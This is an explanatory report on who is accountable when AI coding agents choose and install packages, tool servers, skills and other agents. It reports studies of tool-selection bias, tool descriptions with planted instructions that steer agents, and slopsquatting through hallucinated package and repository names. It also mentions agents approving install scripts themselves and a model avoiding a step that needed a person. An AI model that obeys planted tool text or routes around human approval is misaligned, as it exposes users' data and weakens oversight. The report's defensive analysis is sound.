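# Accountability when AI agents choose and install their own tools and dependencies

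## How AI agents come to adopt software and services

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by choosing which commands to run and which tools to call. Like nearly all modern software, the software that agents write relies heavily on existing code written by others. Programmers used to choose that code, but an agent can now choose it alone, along with online services, sets of ready-made instructions and other agents to help with the work. It often installs or connects to what it has chosen before a person has looked at it. If the choice turns out to be harmful, it is hard to say who should be held accountable, since no person made it.

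A component is anything an agent can take up from outside in this way, and adopting one means selecting it and then installing it or connecting to it. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in the sense lawyers have long used, which is a person who acts on behalf of someone else (the principal).

### Model and harness

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The program around it, called the harness, passes the model its instructions, runs the commands the model proposes, and returns the results. It can also block a command before it runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction in its own coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

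In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) explain that the model can answer a request with an action, such as reading a file, changing one or running a command, instead of with words. The action takes place on the user's machine, and the model responds to the output with another action. If a test fails, the agent attempts a repair and tests again without waiting for the user. Vyskočil and colleagues list the agent's ability to install software it needs without asking the user to do it as both a benefit and a risk.

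It is not always easy to tell whether a given choice comes from the model or the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can change which tools are offered, or when the loop ends, while the model stays the same. The harness also contains the permissions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) says that a reliable harness must determine which tools are available, what each may do, and when a risky action needs a person's approval.

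### The invoice example

The owner of a small firm that sells goods through its website wants customers to be able to download their invoices as PDFs. She types that request to a coding agent on the office laptop.

1. The harness sends the model her request, with some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model proposes to read the website's files, and the harness returns their contents.
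2. The files contain nothing that can produce a PDF. The model settles on using a package, which is reusable code that someone has published under a name and a version number and that a single command can install.
3. The model produces a name for the package. In this case it looks nothing up, and the name comes out of what it learned in training.
4. The model proposes the command "npm install" followed by that name. A registry is a public catalogue from which software can fetch components; npm is the registry for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and also the program that does the fetching.
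5. Depending on its settings, the harness asks the owner for approval, asks a second model, or simply runs the command.
6. The package arrives, together with every other package that it needs. Its name and version go into the website's manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies, meaning the packages it needs in order to run.
7. The model writes a few lines that call the package, and the harness starts the website to test them. The package's code now runs on the laptop.
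8. The agent reports that invoice export works.

At no point did anyone at the firm have to read the package's name, let alone its code.

Agents can also add components without the install command in step 4. *YUL* (2026), which describes a tool that checks the manifest as the agent writes it, reports that agents often type a version directly into the manifest. For some files, no install command exists. The paper gives the example of workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. A check that runs only when there is an install command will miss components added this way.

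### Why installing means running someone else's code

A package is a program that can do whatever the account running it can do. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access as the user, including passwords and login credentials. Unless something confines it, any package the agent installs has the same access. On the firm's laptop, that could include the customer list, the key to the payment service and the password for the web host. A sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine that limits what commands can reach, would reduce that access.

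When an agent installs a package, its owner is also trusting more people than she might suppose. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites an older measurement by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Human programmers were never very careful about this either, since they judge a dependency by its reputation and seldom review its code. Agents have inherited this weakness, and when they do the installing, no person is left who might stop to check.

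Until recently the danger began even before step 7. An npm package could carry install scripts, small programs that ran automatically during installation, and attackers used them to steal credentials without waiting for someone to use the package, according to GitHub (2026), which runs npm. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). A project can approve the scripts of particular packages, and the approvals are recorded in its manifest, package.json (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). But approving is itself a command, so an agent allowed to run commands could presumably issue it, and the record would not necessarily show whether a person was involved. The change also covers only installation, so when the website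 calls the package to make a PDF, the package's code runs as before.

### Tool servers, skills and other agents

Packages are the oldest kind of component, and three newer kinds exist because of agents.

A tool server is a service that offers an agent functions it can call. An accounting company might run one with a function that creates an invoice. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as a replacement for building a separate connection to every data source. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its maintainers (2026). Some tool servers run as a program on the user's own machine. Others run on somebody else's computer, so nothing is installed locally, but the firm's data is sent to that computer. The Model Context Protocol specification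 says that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that the harness must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any of them. It adds that the protocol cannot enforce this, so compliance depends on whoever builds the harness.

A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task, such as laying out an invoice under French tax rules. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the scripts as code the model can run at its discretion, and advises people to install skills only from trusted sources. The instructions deserve as much suspicion as the scripts, because a plain English sentence that tells the agent to send a file somewhere can do the same damage as a program that sends it.

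The last kind of component is another agent. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, an agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and contact address. An agent that needs help consults these cards and hands over tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains the protocol. The first stable version dates from March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The firm's agent could use A2A to pass the checking of customers' tax numbers to the agent of a company the owner has never heard of, and that second agent may adopt components of its own.

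### Three situations of choice

How much an agent's choice depends on the agent varies a good deal with where the options come from.

Sometimes an agent chooses from a list that a person has supplied. Suppose the owner had installed two invoicing skills herself. When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each, and it reads the full instructions when a task seems to match. Agent Skills, the project behind the format, calls this progressive disclosure. The agent chooses between the two skills on weak evidence, since the publisher of a skill usually wrote its description, but the owner has already accepted both.

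An agent may also search an open catalogue, where strangers have posted the entries. The value of a listing as evidence depends on what the operator checks. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official catalogue of tool servers, which is still in preview and holds descriptions that point to packages stored elsewhere. The operators verify that a publisher controls the internet domain or GitHub account in the server's name. They leave code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that draw on the catalogue. They remove malware, but Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and lists servers with security vulnerabilities among the content that is not removed. An entry is therefore fair evidence of whose server it is, but does little to show that the server is safe.

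In the invoice example, the agent named the package from memory, without a list drawn up by a person or a catalogue entry to consult. The command searched npm for that name only afterwards. A name recalled this way may belong to an outdated package, or to none at all, and agents make such mistakes often enough to matter.

Real sessions combine these routes. An agent may recall a package's name and then read its npm entry before installing it, or find the name in a project's setup instructions, which a person wrote, though perhaps not anyone at the firm. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because it shows whether anyone exercised judgement before the agent did.

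### Who controls what

Six parties have a hand in the owner's invoice button.

| Party | In the invoice example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | What the model learned, and so which names it tends to produce |
| Harness maker | The company that wrote the coding program | Which tools and checks exist, and the default permissions |
| Deployer | The firm | Which agent works on which machine, what is within its reach, and the permission settings |
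| User | The owner at her keyboard | The request, and any approvals along the way |
| Publisher | Whoever released the PDF package | The code, its description and every later version |
| Registry operator | GitHub, for npm | Who can publish, what comes down, and what installation does by default |

One company or person can appear in several rows. Anthropic, for example, both develops a model and makes a harness. In a small firm, the deployer and the user are often the same person. In a larger firm they are different people, and the settings reflect that separation.

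Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how much Claude Code can do without asking the user. In Manual mode, it can only read without asking. A mode meant for isolated machines allows nearly everything. In auto mode, which falls between these two, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The user can switch modes with a keystroke, while an organisation can remove auto mode for everyone or forbid particular commands in every mode. Defaults matter a great deal because many people never change them, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode. An owner who left the settings alone might well never be asked about the PDF package. Constant questions might not help either. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all", though this is their judgement rather than a measured result.

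The registry operator's power is easy to overlook because it also works through defaults. Besides turning off install scripts, GitHub now freezes high-impact npm accounts for 72 hours after their email address changes, which gives maintainers time to recover hijacked accounts. *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GitHub also sells enterprises a service that checks packages against their own policies before installation and can block known malware and brand-new versions.

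Hijacked accounts also complicate the publisher's row, because the person who wrote a useful package may have no connection to the person who added malicious code to its latest version. A package that was trustworthy last month may not be trustworthy today.

### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

Suppose the PDF package copies the firm's customer records to an unknown server. "Who did this?" now has at least four meanings.

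The incident would not have happened if the publisher had not written the code, the model had not produced the name, the harness had not run the command, or the owner had not asked for invoices. Each of them helped cause it, but that does little to settle who is accountable, because people who did nothing wrong can also be among the causes.

Someone is responsible for a failure if it was their job to get the thing right, so the failure counts against them. Even when it is clear what caused an agent to install an unsafe package, people can disagree about whether choosing a safe one was the owner's job, the harness maker's, or anyone's.

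Being accountable means owing someone an explanation of a decision and having to answer for it. Even if the owner took all reasonable care, the firm will be accountable to its customers, who gave it their addresses and have no dealings with npm.

A party is liable if it has a legal duty to compensate for the harm. In some cases the law imposes that duty only on a party that was careless, and in others it applies regardless of carelessness, so a party can be liable without being at fault. If the publisher is a thief using a false name, the thief is clearly responsible and legally liable, but the customers will not recover any money.

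The agent is a cause of the leak on any account, but it has no money to pay compensation. If asked why it chose that package, it will give reasons, but they may not be what led to the choice.

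## Choice: what makes an agent prefer one tool to another

An agent's own explanation of why it picked a PDF package is weak evidence, so researchers study its choices instead. They offer a model several tools that do the same job and count how often it picks each one. When no tool is clearly better, a preference for one must come from something other than the quality of the result.

An agent chooses a tool in the limited sense that several options are open and the model settles on one. It is less clear that it chooses for reasons, as a careful buyer would. It needs no reason to pick among equally good tools, just as a shopper needs none to take the nearest of five identical tins. But whatever influences an agent when the tools are equal probably still influences it when one of them is slow, overpriced or malicious, and the user will seldom know whether the tools are equal.

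### Preferences among equal tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, built their test from RapidAPI, a marketplace of online services that programs can call. They sorted 50 services into ten groups of five, one group per task, such as weather forecasting, translation or finding the coordinates of an address. They had a language model write 100 requests per group that any of the five services could satisfy, then removed by hand those that favoured one provider. They gave seven models each request with the five tools' names, descriptions and parameters (the inputs a tool accepts).

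On the researchers' definition, an unbiased model would pick each of K equivalent tools with probability 1/K. They measure bias as the total variation distance between the model's actual picks and that even split:

δ = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of picks that go to tool i, and the sum runs over all K tools. Suppose the owner's agent had five equally good PDF tools and picked them 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the time. An even split would give each tool 20 percent. The favourite is 0.4 above that and the other four are each 0.1 below it, so the gaps add up to 0.8. We halve that because every pick the favourite gains is one that another tool loses, which gives a distance of 0.4. This means 40 percent of the picks would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, the highest possible distance is 0.8, for a model that always picks the same one.

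Models also tend to favour tools near the top of a list. To separate this from a preference for particular tools, the researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. They then applied the same formula to positions. A model that always picks the first tool listed uses all five equally often across the rotations, so it scores 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions.

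| Model | Bias between tools | Bias between positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

All seven models chose far from evenly among tools that did the same thing. Usually a model either had a favourite and chose it wherever it appeared in the list, or had no clear favourite and chose a tool near the top. In the group for finding coordinates, some tools were picked ten times as often as others. Most of the newer models favoured the same tools, so one model's preferences do not cancel out another's.

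These models are now old, and within the Qwen3 family the larger ones were less biased, so the figures may overstate the problem for current agents. The even split is also a debatable standard, because the researchers judged whether tools were equivalent largely from their descriptions, and the tools may still differ in speed, price or reliability. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of software libraries, rejects the even split as a baseline because real libraries are rarely equally suitable. It proposes to record the favourite's share of choices and whether different agents have the same favourite. The scores in the table suggest that models respond to something besides usefulness, but they do not show how many choices were bad.

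### What moves the choice

Blankenstein and colleagues looked for the causes in three ways. They first recorded seven features of each tool, including its age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words, and checked which ones correlated with its popularity. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, though the last could be due to chance. Promotional words such as "efficient" and "robust" hardly mattered. Together, the seven features explained only 14 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's picks and 39 percent in ToolLLaMA's.

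The researchers then swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group and left everything else alone. About a third of Gemini's picks shifted on average, though in one group the two tools traded places in popularity and in another the swap made almost no difference. Scrambling the names had smaller and less predictable effects. When the researchers turned all the descriptions and parameter texts into gibberish, the picks became more lopsided, although there was now less to base a preference on. The models were evidently relying on something else, which the study does not identify.

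In the third experiment, the researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that kept mentioning one language-detection service. That service's share of the picks rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, with nearly all of the gain in the first third of the training. Repeated mentions can therefore make a model more likely to pick a tool, but they did not make this service a favourite, since an even split would have given it 20 percent.

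The proposed remedy is to separate finding suitable tools from picking one. A small model filters the list down to the tools that can handle the request, and the program then picks one of these at random. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6 percent of the tools the filter kept were suitable, but it also dropped about 11 percent of the suitable ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's average score fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

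This works well against unfairness between publishers but does little for the firm's security. The filter checks only whether a tool can do the job, so a PDF tool that also copies the customer list has the same chance of being chosen as one that doesn't. A publisher could also improve its odds by listing the same tool under several names.

### Writing for the agent

If the wording of a tool's description affects whether an agent chooses it, publishers can write descriptions that get their tools chosen more often. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much edited descriptions can shift choices. They took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one tool that could answer it, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They presented each pair in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the two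 descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80 percent of cases and the second in 14 percent.

The single edit that increased use the most called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and said it "should be called whenever possible". With this edit, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the tool more than seven times as often as its twin. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" multiplied its use by 4.3 with GPT-4.1 and by 1.8 with Qwen. Adding "Developed by Google" raised use by about 40 percent with GPT-4.1 but had no effect with Qwen, and claims about the number of users followed the same pattern. Combining several edits gave the tool more than eleven times the use of its twin. The set-up did not require any of these statements to be true.

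This seems to conflict with the finding that promotional words hardly matter, but the two studies tested different wording. Blankenstein and colleagues counted mild praise in descriptions that publishers had already written, while Faghih and colleagues added superlatives and outright instructions. Mild praise may have little effect on an agent's choice while an instruction such as "use this one" has a large effect. The exact ratios are out of date because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the underlying weakness persists wherever an agent can see only what publishers have written about their tools and not the code.

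Accurate wording also has a large effect. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled ten groups of five real MCP servers that did the same work, such as handling files or managing calendars. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to be correct and complete and left the other four unchanged. The model, gpt-4o-mini, picked the rewritten server 72 percent of the time, and between 65 and 81 percent depending on the group. On the measure above, that is at least 0.52 from an even split. The researchers compared the 72 percent with the 20 percent each server would get in an even split, not with its share before the rewrite, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

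Good descriptions stand out partly because many others are bad. Wang and colleagues also compared descriptions with code across 10,831 MCP servers collected by March 2025. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description misstated the meaning of an input and 3,093 in which it did not explain what the tool returns. Repeated tool names were more common, with 7,894 cases, since many developers use generic names such as "read_file". A language model did much of the sorting, so the counts are approximate. The researchers attribute the faults to developers writing the description last, after the code, which suggests neglect more than deceit. Either way, the agent can be misinformed even when it reads the description correctly.

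### Habits, defaults and house brands

*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that in longer conversations models tend to reuse tools they have already picked, even after intervening exchanges with the user. This can lead a model to use the wrong tool for a later request. Some consistency is sensible, because a website with one payment service is easier to maintain than a website with three. But if the agent's first pick was close to arbitrary, later picks that repeat it are too.

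Coding agents also have strong default preferences among commercial products. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found early signs of this in code from seven models, where more than 78 percent of the speech recognition programs relied on Google's services. More recent figures come from Amplifying, a firm that measures what agents pick and sells such measurements to software vendors. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication". Where they could identify a main pick, the agent chose Stripe for payments 91 percent of the time and GitHub Actions for automated jobs 94 percent of the time. The top choice stayed fairly stable when they rephrased the request. They concede they cannot tell whether the agent picks a product because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

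The firm repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports that the model often mentioned several popular products but never picked them. Its most frequent choice was to write the code itself, which it did in 21 percent of the identifiable picks, compared with 11 percent for a model from the previous year. In one case, the reason it gave for building its own login system was that the outside service, Supabase, needed an account and access keys that only a person could create. If this is common, agents will drift towards tools they can adopt without involving anyone, and vendors will lose sales by requiring a sign-up step that would have drawn the owner's attention to the choice.

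Some defaults match the interests of the company that made the model. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compares how two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, answered the same requests. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27 percent of answers about switching website features on and off, while Claude Code never made it the main recommendation. Claude Code recommended Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns, in 63 percent of the relevant answers, against 13 percent for Codex. The Bun comparison uses only 30 answers from each agent, and Ong warns that the correlation does not show deliberate steering.

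*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) has a better design. It set 20 programming tasks for which several large providers offer comparable services, and measured how much more often a model used services from a provider it had ties to than three models without such ties did. Unlike an even split, this baseline accounts for services that are popular with every model. When models simply wrote code, six of the ten with ties to a provider showed a significant preference, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When they worked as agents on ten-file projects, the largest gap rose to 39.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90 percent of its choices in later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Listing the alternatives in the request did not reliably reduce the preference.

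Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent, and a model may just have been trained on more of its maker's documentation. Still, the user gets advice that favours the maker's own products. She might expect a human adviser to disclose such a connection. Whether this bias could breach a duty of loyalty is a question for agency law.

The owner's earlier decisions can override an agent's defaults. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on matters of style, such as how to name the fields in a reply. In projects with no earlier example, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. If agents choose packages the same way, a firm whose website already uses a PDF package has in effect told the agent to use that package, while a firm with no existing code gets the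 agent's default.

### What a skewed choice does to the market

Many online services charge per request, so an agent's choice of tool directly affects the provider's income. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that if models pick one tool ten times as often as an equivalent one because of favourable wording, its publisher can expect ten times the revenue. They estimate that RapidAPI, with nine billion requests a month at a minimum recommended price of $0.00003, brings its developers at least $270,000 a month. Nobody knows how much of that traffic comes from agents. Users can lose too, if the favoured tool is slower or more expensive than its rivals, and an attacker who knows which phrases attract a model can exploit its preferences more easily.

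Some firms now offer to help publishers influence which tools agents choose. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a study by Armature, a company that sells "growth services" to makers of developer tools and says it researches how to influence coding agents' choices. Armature gave three coding agents identical tasks, and all three chose the same vendor in only 42 percent of cases. Some choices depended on small details in a product's description. Mailgun, an email service, regularly lost to a competitor once agents had read "1-day retention" in the description of its free plan. That limit may be a good reason to choose a competitor, but Mailgun could also use the finding to reword the description.

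### Does the publisher share responsibility for being chosen?

Publishers write the descriptions that sway an agent's choice, and some pay for help in swaying it. A publisher therefore seems to share responsibility when an agent adopts its tool, in addition to being responsible for its code. This matters most when the code is wrong for the job rather than malicious. Suppose the firm's agent searches a catalogue and picks a PDF tool that its publisher calls the most effective available. The tool mishandles French tax, and the firm sends out faulty invoices for a year. The owner never saw the description, but the publisher's claim may be why the agent passed over four better tools.

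One objection to treating influence as enough for responsibility is that honest advertising influences human buyers too. A baker does not share responsibility for a customer's decision to buy bread, even if an attractive sign brought her in. The experiment by Wang and colleagues strengthens this objection, because the accurate and complete description received 72 percent of the picks. If influence were enough, the publisher who documented its tool most carefully would bear the largest share of responsibility, which cannot be right.

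When GPT-4.1 was offered two tools that were identical except for a boast in one's description, it favoured the one with the boast by seven to one. A common argument is that human buyers are harder to sway because they recognise advertising, discount sellers' claims and can ask a friend. A phrase such as "should be called whenever possible" is also closer to an order than an advertisement. Tool descriptions reach the model in the same stretch of text as the rest of its instructions, so an outsider who writes one can, in effect, give orders to a firm's agent.

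People fall for empty slogans too, and if an agent is gullible, the responsibility lies first with whoever let it choose tools. The harness maker could shuffle the list so that no tool benefits from its position, and the deployer could limit the agent to tools that a person has accepted. Tool descriptions still differ in how they influence an agent. "Handles French tax rules" gives the agent a reason that holds up if someone checks it, while a false claim or a bare order to use the tool works only as long as nobody checks. Wang and colleagues count telling an agent when to use a tool as part of a good description. "Use this to turn an invoice into a PDF" is useful guidance, but no tool should be called whenever possible.

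A publisher is responsible for its tool and for how it describes that tool. It shares responsibility for an agent's decision to use the tool only if it influenced that decision with false claims or planted instructions. Even then, the harness maker and the deployer keep their full responsibility.

Showing that the wording tipped a particular choice is harder, since position, training and the maker's own products also affect the choice. Unlike with a human buyer, an investigator can run an agent's choice again with the sentence removed, but she would need many runs and the same version of the model. Blankenstein and colleagues had to redo their DeepSeek tests because the model behind the service changed without notice partway through.

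The argument also applies only if the agent read a description. In the original invoice example it didn't, because the model produced the package's name from memory. The model may have seen the publisher's words during training, along with everything else people had written about PDF packages, but no one could trace the choice back to the publisher's words.

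## Mistaken choice: vulnerable versions and components that do not exist

An agent's choice is a mistake if a fact that anyone could have looked up at the time ruled it out. For components, the facts that matter most are whether the component exists and whether the chosen version has a publicly known security flaw that another version fixes. A coding agent that picks Stripe for payments nine times out of ten may have a poor preference, but this isn't a mistake, because sensible people disagree about payment services.

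### Versions with known flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. When someone finds one in a package, the maintainers usually release a corrected version, and public databases list the affected versions. The flawed version generally stays in the registry and installs without a warning. *YUL* found that agents often type a version from memory. Someone may have discovered a vulnerability in that version after the model learned of it.

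*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Purdue University, measured how often agents choose such versions in practice. It compared the dependencies that agents and people chose in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The data came from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public collection assembled from the work of five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The study used the part that covers 2,807 popular GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's code and its history), with 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people.

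The researchers found 117,062 dependency changes, of which agents made 53,277. Agents added a package in 45 percent of their changes, removed one in 29.5 percent and changed a version in 25.5 percent. For each addition or update, the researchers looked up the version in a vulnerability database and counted only flaws that were public before the author submitted the pull request, so nobody is blamed for flaws disclosed later.

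| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a safe version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to become safe | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

In about one in seven of the agents' 924 vulnerable choices, no safe version existed, so the choice was not an error. In the other roughly 800 cases, or 2.1 percent of all the versions they chose, an agent took a vulnerable version although a safe one was available. The agents' bad choices also tended to take more work to undo. They needed a major upgrade, which may break code written for the old version, nearly three times as often as people's choices did. However, 23 percent of the vulnerabilities that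 people introduced were critical, the most severe grade, compared with 12 percent for agents.

The net effect is the most striking result but also the weakest evidence against agents. The two groups differ by 1,414 vulnerabilities in net terms. Less than a fifth of that gap comes from agents introducing 265 more than people did, and the rest comes from people fixing 1,149 more. How many vulnerabilities someone fixes depends heavily on their task. A maintainer who spends an afternoon clearing security warnings will fix dozens, while an agent adding an invoice button may have none to fix. Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the two groups worked on the same kinds of task, and offer the human figures only as context. The tasks probably did differ, since people's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes and agents' averaged fewer than two.

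The agents' changes may also be concentrated in a few pull requests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the same collection and found that only 1.3 percent added a new dependency. The two studies may count additions differently, but if a few pull requests each added dozens of packages, a few bad sessions could noticeably change the Purdue percentages. The agents are also old by now, since *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) dates the pull requests from December 2024 to August 2025. The Purdue study is good evidence that agents make this error at a low but real rate, but not that a person given the same task would have done better.

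Sometimes an agent installs a vulnerable version that someone else chose. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, researchers asked agents to set up projects whose own files listed versions with known vulnerabilities. All nine combinations of harness and model installed the vulnerable version in every one of their 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 often identified the vulnerability, but only after installing the package. Whoever wrote the file made the first mistake, and the agent missed a chance to correct it.

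### A benchmark for dependency decisions

The usual benchmarks for coding agents check whether the finished program works, and a program with a vulnerable package can work perfectly well. Singla and colleagues therefore propose DepDec-Bench, a benchmark that would also score the choice of dependencies. It has four families of tasks:

- **Reuse-available:** the project already contains a suitable package, and the agent should use it instead of adding another or writing its own version.
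- **Justified-add:** the project lacks something it needs, and the agent should add a package from an approved list.
- **Avoid-unnecessary:** the agent could add a package but doesn't need to, because the programming language or the project's own code already does the job.
- **Policy-safe selection:** the agent has to change a version, and must avoid versions that are banned or that had known vulnerabilities on a fixed reference date.

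The invoice request would be a justified-add task, because nothing on the firm's website could produce a PDF. If the website had already used a PDF package, the same request would have tested reuse. The group plans pairs of tasks that differ only in this way, to see whether an agent notices what a project already has.

Each task comes in two forms, one that gives the agent the rules for choosing dependencies and one that doesn't. The benchmark scores both against the same rules. Comparing the results helps assign responsibility. An agent that breaks a rule it has read is unreliable, and its deployer could hardly have prevented the error by giving clearer instructions. If the agent fails only when nobody states the rule, the deployer could have prevented the error by stating it, provided she knew she had to.

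Some of the rules are open to dispute. In one example, the agent must verify a digital signature, and a home-made check counts as unsafe even if it works. That rule is sound for cryptography, but in other tasks writing a few lines of code is better than installing a stranger's package. The group accepts that some tasks may have no single right answer. DepDec-Bench is only a design so far, and the paper contains no agent scores.

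### Why models invent names

Models also produce names of components that don't exist, because they generate a name piece by piece, choosing pieces that are likely to follow the preceding text. For a famous package, the likely continuation is the real name, which appeared many times in the training data. For a rare one, it may be a name that only sounds right, and nothing in this process checks whether the name is in a registry.

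Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, gave older models 100 web programming tasks and checked their answers for made-up package names. Most answers contained none. The made-up names clustered in tasks that combined several new or specialised technologies, where the models joined familiar word parts into plausible names. Some tools also used the name of a real package from another programming language. On the ten tasks with the most made-up names, coding agents that could search or test their work produced about half as many as the models alone.

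One model, for instance, used a JavaScript package called "@opentelemetry/auto". OpenTelemetry is a real project for monitoring software, and it has a package called "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node", which the model used correctly in the next line. The shorter name follows the project's naming style, but no such package exists. (It is a harmless example, because only the project itself can publish under that prefix.)

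Some packages also have one name in the registry and another in code. Python programmers install "scikit-image" but import it as "skimage", so a model may well try to install "skimage". *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer, automatically checked 823 package names they produced, and flagged 21.7 percent. Half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, the Python registry. The other half, including "skimage", existed but had suspicious-looking entries. An agent that installs one of these gets no error message, even if it is the wrong package.

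The rate is lower in larger models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, close to the 5.2 percent Spracklen and colleagues reported in 2025 for an earlier generation of commercial models. The models answered without tools, so an agent that looks up package names should do better.

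### Why the same names recur

An invented name does little damage by itself, because the install command fails and the agent tries something else after reading the error message. If each invented name appeared only once, outsiders could not exploit it.

But many of the invented names recur. Churilov found 104 that all five models had invented independently. More than half differed from a real package's name by a single character. He suggests that the models overlap because they learned from much the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which refer to a package by an informal name, and because they extend the same naming conventions too far, as in the OpenTelemetry example. If he is right, no developer can remove the problem by retraining its own model, because the other models would keep producing the same names.

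Models keep inventing some of the same package names, which gives an attacker time to publish malicious code under one of them. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Once the malicious package exists, the install command that used to fail succeeds, and the installation looks normal to the agent. The attacker never has to contact the victim or break into anything. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

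Attackers seem to have registered few invented names so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked. At least one contained malware, but he did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. The full list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. This made no detectable difference, though the study could have detected only a large one. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

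### Invented repositories and skills

Agents make up names far more often when they have to complete an address. A GitHub address consists of an owner's name and a project's name, and people tend to remember only the project. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, tested six models by giving them only a project's name and asking for the command to copy the project. The models gave the wrong address in 92.4 percent of answers for ten popular projects from 2025, compared with 0.9 percent for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. Some of the wrong addresses belonged to real but unrelated owners. In 27 percent of the answers about the recent projects, the owner did not exist, so a stranger could have claimed the name.

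The researchers then tested finished products. For coding agents, they registered one commonly invented address, placed a harmless copy of the real project there and counted how often each agent fetched it. For personal assistants, they asked for three skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills, and counted how often the assistant requested a nonexistent one.

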